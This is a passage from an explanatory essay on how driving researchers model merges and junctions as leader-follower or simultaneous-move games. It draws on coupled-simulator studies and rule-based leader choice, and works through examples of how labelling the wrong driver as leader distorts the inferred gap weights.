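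T may change speed after M without responding to M's change. Suppose T notices M on the ramp, expects M to speed up and decides to make room, but doesn't need to brake yet. M then speeds up, and T brakes a second later, as T would have done even without seeing M speed up. The recording shows M changing speed first, but T acted on a forecast, as in the simultaneous-move model.

M may also change first without leading. Suppose M speeds up to find out whether T will make room, ready to drop back if T doesn't. If T holds speed and M gives up, T has settled the encounter by not reacting, since M never committed to going ahead. A driver who leads by holding speed can never be the first to change, so Li and colleagues would count this encounter as one-sided, with M as the only driver who changed.

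A leader can change speed and still stay below the threshold. In the hand-solved merge, M gains only 0.59 metres by speeding up when it leads a T with a gap weight of 3. Spread evenly over three seconds, that makes M 0.2 m/s faster, too little to detect. T loses 7.06 metres by braking, so T, the follower, would appear to be the only driver who acted.

Two drivers who change speed at the same moment may still be leader and follower, if both could tell from their positions who would lead. T can then work out a response before M speeds up.

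Li and colleagues accept that timing alone doesn't establish what drivers knew or wanted, or what strategy they used. Timing can still be evidence against a particular explanation. If T brakes a full second before M's speed changes, T can't be responding to that change, although T may be responding to M's indicator, which Li and colleagues leave out of their analysis.

### Two people merging in a simulator

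In a simulator, the experimenter controls what each driver sees and when. But *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) notes that most simulator studies of how people drive around automated cars use preprogrammed cars that don't react. The person therefore can't act as a leader in these studies, as in the demonstrations that Sadigh collected, because the other car won't respond to what they do.

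Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024), in *Human Merging Behavior in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, had a person drive each car. Eighteen volunteers, with an average age of 25, drove in nine fixed pairs. Each driver saw both cars from above and used pedals to control their own car's speed but did not steer. A curtain and headphones separated the drivers so that they could communicate only through the cars' movements.

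The cars started in a tunnel, where the drivers could watch both cars but not control them. The drivers gained control once both cars had left the tunnel, about five seconds before the lanes joined. Siebinga and colleagues told the drivers to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision, and said that neither car had right of way. After a crash, the pair had to wait 20 seconds.

Across 11 conditions, Siebinga and colleagues varied which car was faster, by up to 0.8 m/s, and which would be ahead at the merge point, by up to 4 metres. In every condition, the cars would have collided if neither driver had acted. Each pair drove every condition ten times, for 990 merges in total.

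The starting positions and speeds largely decided who went first. In five of the ten conditions that gave one car an advantage, the same car went first every time for all nine pairs, and a sixth condition had a single exception. When neither car had an advantage, the outcomes split almost evenly. *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (2023), an earlier version, estimates that a driver who would arrive 2 metres ahead at equal speed had roughly a 90% chance of going first. If the cars would arrive at the same time, the slower one usually went first, because it had come out of the tunnel ahead.

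We can therefore infer little about what drivers want from who went first, unless they started nearly level. Siebinga and colleagues warn against calling drivers rude or courteous on that basis, which an earlier study of recorded merges did. The lack of right of way may have exaggerated the effect of position, but they see no reason for that effect to disappear on real roads.

Most drivers seemed to have a plan before they could act. In most merges, the driver who ended up going first began by accelerating, while the other began by braking. The timing makes these encounters concurrent, but the drivers had watched both cars in the tunnel and formed compatible ideas about who would go first. Their behaviour is equally consistent with a simultaneous-move equilibrium and with a game in which both drivers recognised the same leader.

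The experiment can't show how often real drivers act at the same time, because it gave both drivers control at the same instant. On a real road, one driver often sees the other first. In a pilot study, drivers in the tunnel could see only their own car, and they accelerated as soon as they came out, anticipating another car. Siebinga and colleagues then made both cars visible, because a decision made before seeing the other car isn't an interaction. Real traffic probably also contains drivers who act early on a guess about a car they haven't seen, and the independent model describes them better than a leader-follower model does.

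Drivers revised their plans intermittently, typically holding one level of acceleration or braking for a while and then switching abruptly to another. Siebinga and colleagues infer that drivers look for a plan that is good enough and keep it until it stops working. This is a problem for reward functions that penalise the squared difference from a desired speed, because a driver who continuously minimised that penalty would change speed smoothly. An analyst who fits such a function may mistake the timing of a driver's decisions for a preference about acceleration.

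Each driver is briefly committed between decisions, much like the leader in a leader-follower game, but either driver can be the next to reconsider. Sometimes a driver braked for a moment, then accelerated and went first, which could easily mislead the other driver. Twenty-eight of the 990 merges ended in a collision.

The pairs also differed in how they shared the work of avoiding a collision. In *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023), an analysis of the same merges, both drivers contributed about equally in some pairs, while in others one driver did almost everything and the other hardly changed speed. The paper attributes the difference to tolerance for risk. In its model, each driver has a plan and a belief about where the other car will be, and changes the plan when the risk of a collision exceeds a personal limit. The model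 has no leader and no equilibrium, but it reproduces the human gaps well on average (4.8 metres, against 4.5 for the real drivers). It also produces 29 collisions.

However, a passive driver may not be tolerant of risk. As in the hand-solved merge, the driver may care about the gap as much as anyone but expect this particular partner to make room. Siebinga and colleagues found no sign of learning after the practice runs, which is some evidence against this explanation, but most of the pairs already knew each other and may have settled into roles early. The researchers suggest pairing drivers at random in future, which would provide the change of partner that exposed the wrong order of moves in the hand-solved merge.

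In *Characterizing Human Feedback-Based Control in Naturalistic Driving Interactions via Gaussian Process Regression*, DiPirro, Devonport and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic setting. Eighty-five pairs of people in Israel and New York drove in virtual reality, from the driver's seat, to a four-way intersection without signs. The paper analyses the scenario in which the two drivers approached from opposite directions and both had to turn left. It calls the first car to cross the "leading" car. This makes the recordings easy to sort, but it defines the leader by the outcome. The first driver to cross may have done so only because the other chose to wait.

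An experimenter could test more directly whether a driver is following by delaying that driver's view of the other car by a second. A follower would then brake about a second later than usual, while a driver acting on an earlier forecast would brake at the usual time.

### Rules for choosing a leader

Modellers who need a leader often choose one by rule. Li, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections*, simulate junctions without lights or signs and choose the leader by right of way. The car nearer the junction leads. If both cars are already inside, the one nearer its exit leads. If distance doesn't decide it, the car on the right leads when the two come from adjacent roads. If neither rule decides it, a car going straight leads one that is turning.

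These rules apply to two cars at a time and can produce a circle with no overall leader. If four cars reach a crossroads from different directions at the same moment, each leads one neighbour and follows the other. All four may then wait or get stuck in the middle.

Li, Yao and colleagues don't use the standard follower, because drivers react with a delay and can take the leader's current action into account only at the next step. They assume that the follower protects against this uncertainty by choosing the action with the best worst case. With $u_L$ and $u_F$ for the leader's and the follower's actions,

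$$u_F^* = \arg\max_{u_F}\,\min_{u_L}\, R_F(u_L,u_F), \qquad u_L^* = \arg\max_{u_L}\, R_L(u_L,u_F^*)$$

The leader knows that the follower is guarding against the worst and can therefore drive more boldly.

But this leader can't influence the follower within a single step, because $u_F^*$ doesn't depend on what the leader does. In the hand-solved merge, $dy/dx$ becomes zero and M's condition is $x = \theta_M s$, the same as with simultaneous moves. Li, Yao and colleagues also consider a version in which the leader guards against the worst case and the follower best-responds, which they note gives the same equations with the labels swapped. They chose their labels to give the advantage to the car with right of way, so "leader" in their model means the driver with priority rather than the one who commits first.

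Right of way is less helpful on a crowded on-ramp, where through drivers may or may not let a car in. *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines the leader as the driver who intends to go ahead and the follower as the one who intends to yield, regardless of the cars' positions. The automated car starts with a probability that each through driver is a leader. At every step, it predicts the driver's movement under each role, then raises the probability of the role that gave the better prediction.

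In this model, a leader can still give way. A merging driver becomes more determined to merge as the end of the lane approaches. A through driver who meant to go first can predict this and slow down for safety. An analyst who defined the leader as whoever went first would then name the merging driver, while Liu and colleagues would name the through driver.

In tests with recorded traffic from US Highway 101, the automated car merged safely 97.5% of the time. This shows that the controller copes with varied traffic, but not that the inferred roles are right, because the other cars followed their recorded paths and couldn't respond to the automated car. Liu and colleagues assume that a driver keeps one role throughout the merge, which doesn't fit the simulator drivers who braked and then went first. The leadership inference described earlier, which was tested on simulated trajectories, allows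 the leader to change.

### What the wrong leader does to the gap weight

An analyst who treats the first driver to change speed as the leader will mislabel the drivers when a follower brakes early or a leader changes speed too gently to be detected. Followers mistaken for leaders would then look more cautious than they are, as in the hand-solved merge.

If T could have gone first but let M in, an analyst who treats the first car to cross as the leader misses T's courtesy, as in the go-or-yield game.

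Arrival order can cause a larger error when combined with the cautious follower of Li, Yao and colleagues. Suppose M leads, both weights are 1, and the worst M can do is not speed up at all. T guards against that by braking 5 metres. M then speeds up by 2.5 metres, leaving a shortfall of 2.5. An analyst who knows that M led recovers both weights:

$$\theta_T = \frac{y}{D-y} = \frac{5}{5} = 1, \qquad \theta_M = \frac{x}{s} = \frac{2.5}{2.5} = 1$$

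Now suppose M was further from the merge point than T but pressed ahead anyway. By arrival order, T was the leader, so the analyst swaps the two formulas and gets

$$\theta_T = \frac{y}{s} = 2, \qquad \theta_M = \frac{x}{D-x} = \frac{2.5}{7.5} = 0.33$$

T appears to care six times as much about the gap as M does, although they care about it equally. The arrival rule fails when a driver goes out of turn, so it would make drivers who give way to pushy ones look more cautious than they are. The simulator results suggest that out-of-turn merges are uncommon, but those merges matter most in a study of aggressive driving.

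Identifying the leader correctly isn't enough if the analyst wrongly assumes that the follower guards against the worst case. In the original merge, T saw M speed up and chose its best response, braking by 4 metres. An analyst who correctly treats M as the leader but assumes that T was guarding against the worst case infers weights of 0.5 for M and 0.67 for T.

The method of Liu and colleagues has a different problem. It uses the same reward function for every driver, so an unusually cautious or hurried driver can appear to be in the other role. Suppose the analyst assumes a gap weight of 1 for everybody. T should then brake by 5 metres as a follower but by only 2.5 as a leader, because a leading T counts on M to gain 5 metres. A leading T whose real weight is 4 brakes by 4 metres, which is closer to 5 than to 2.5, so the analyst takes T for a follower. If the analyst then estimates T's weight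 as a follower's, the result is 0.67 instead of 4.

If T follows and has a weight of 0.5, it brakes by 3.33 metres and looks like a leader with a weight of 2. The hurried driver then appears three times as cautious as the careful one, although the careful driver's true weight is eight times as high. An automated car might work well enough despite this error, because it only needs a rough prediction of how far T will brake. The error matters more to a researcher who wants to know how much each driver cares about the gap.
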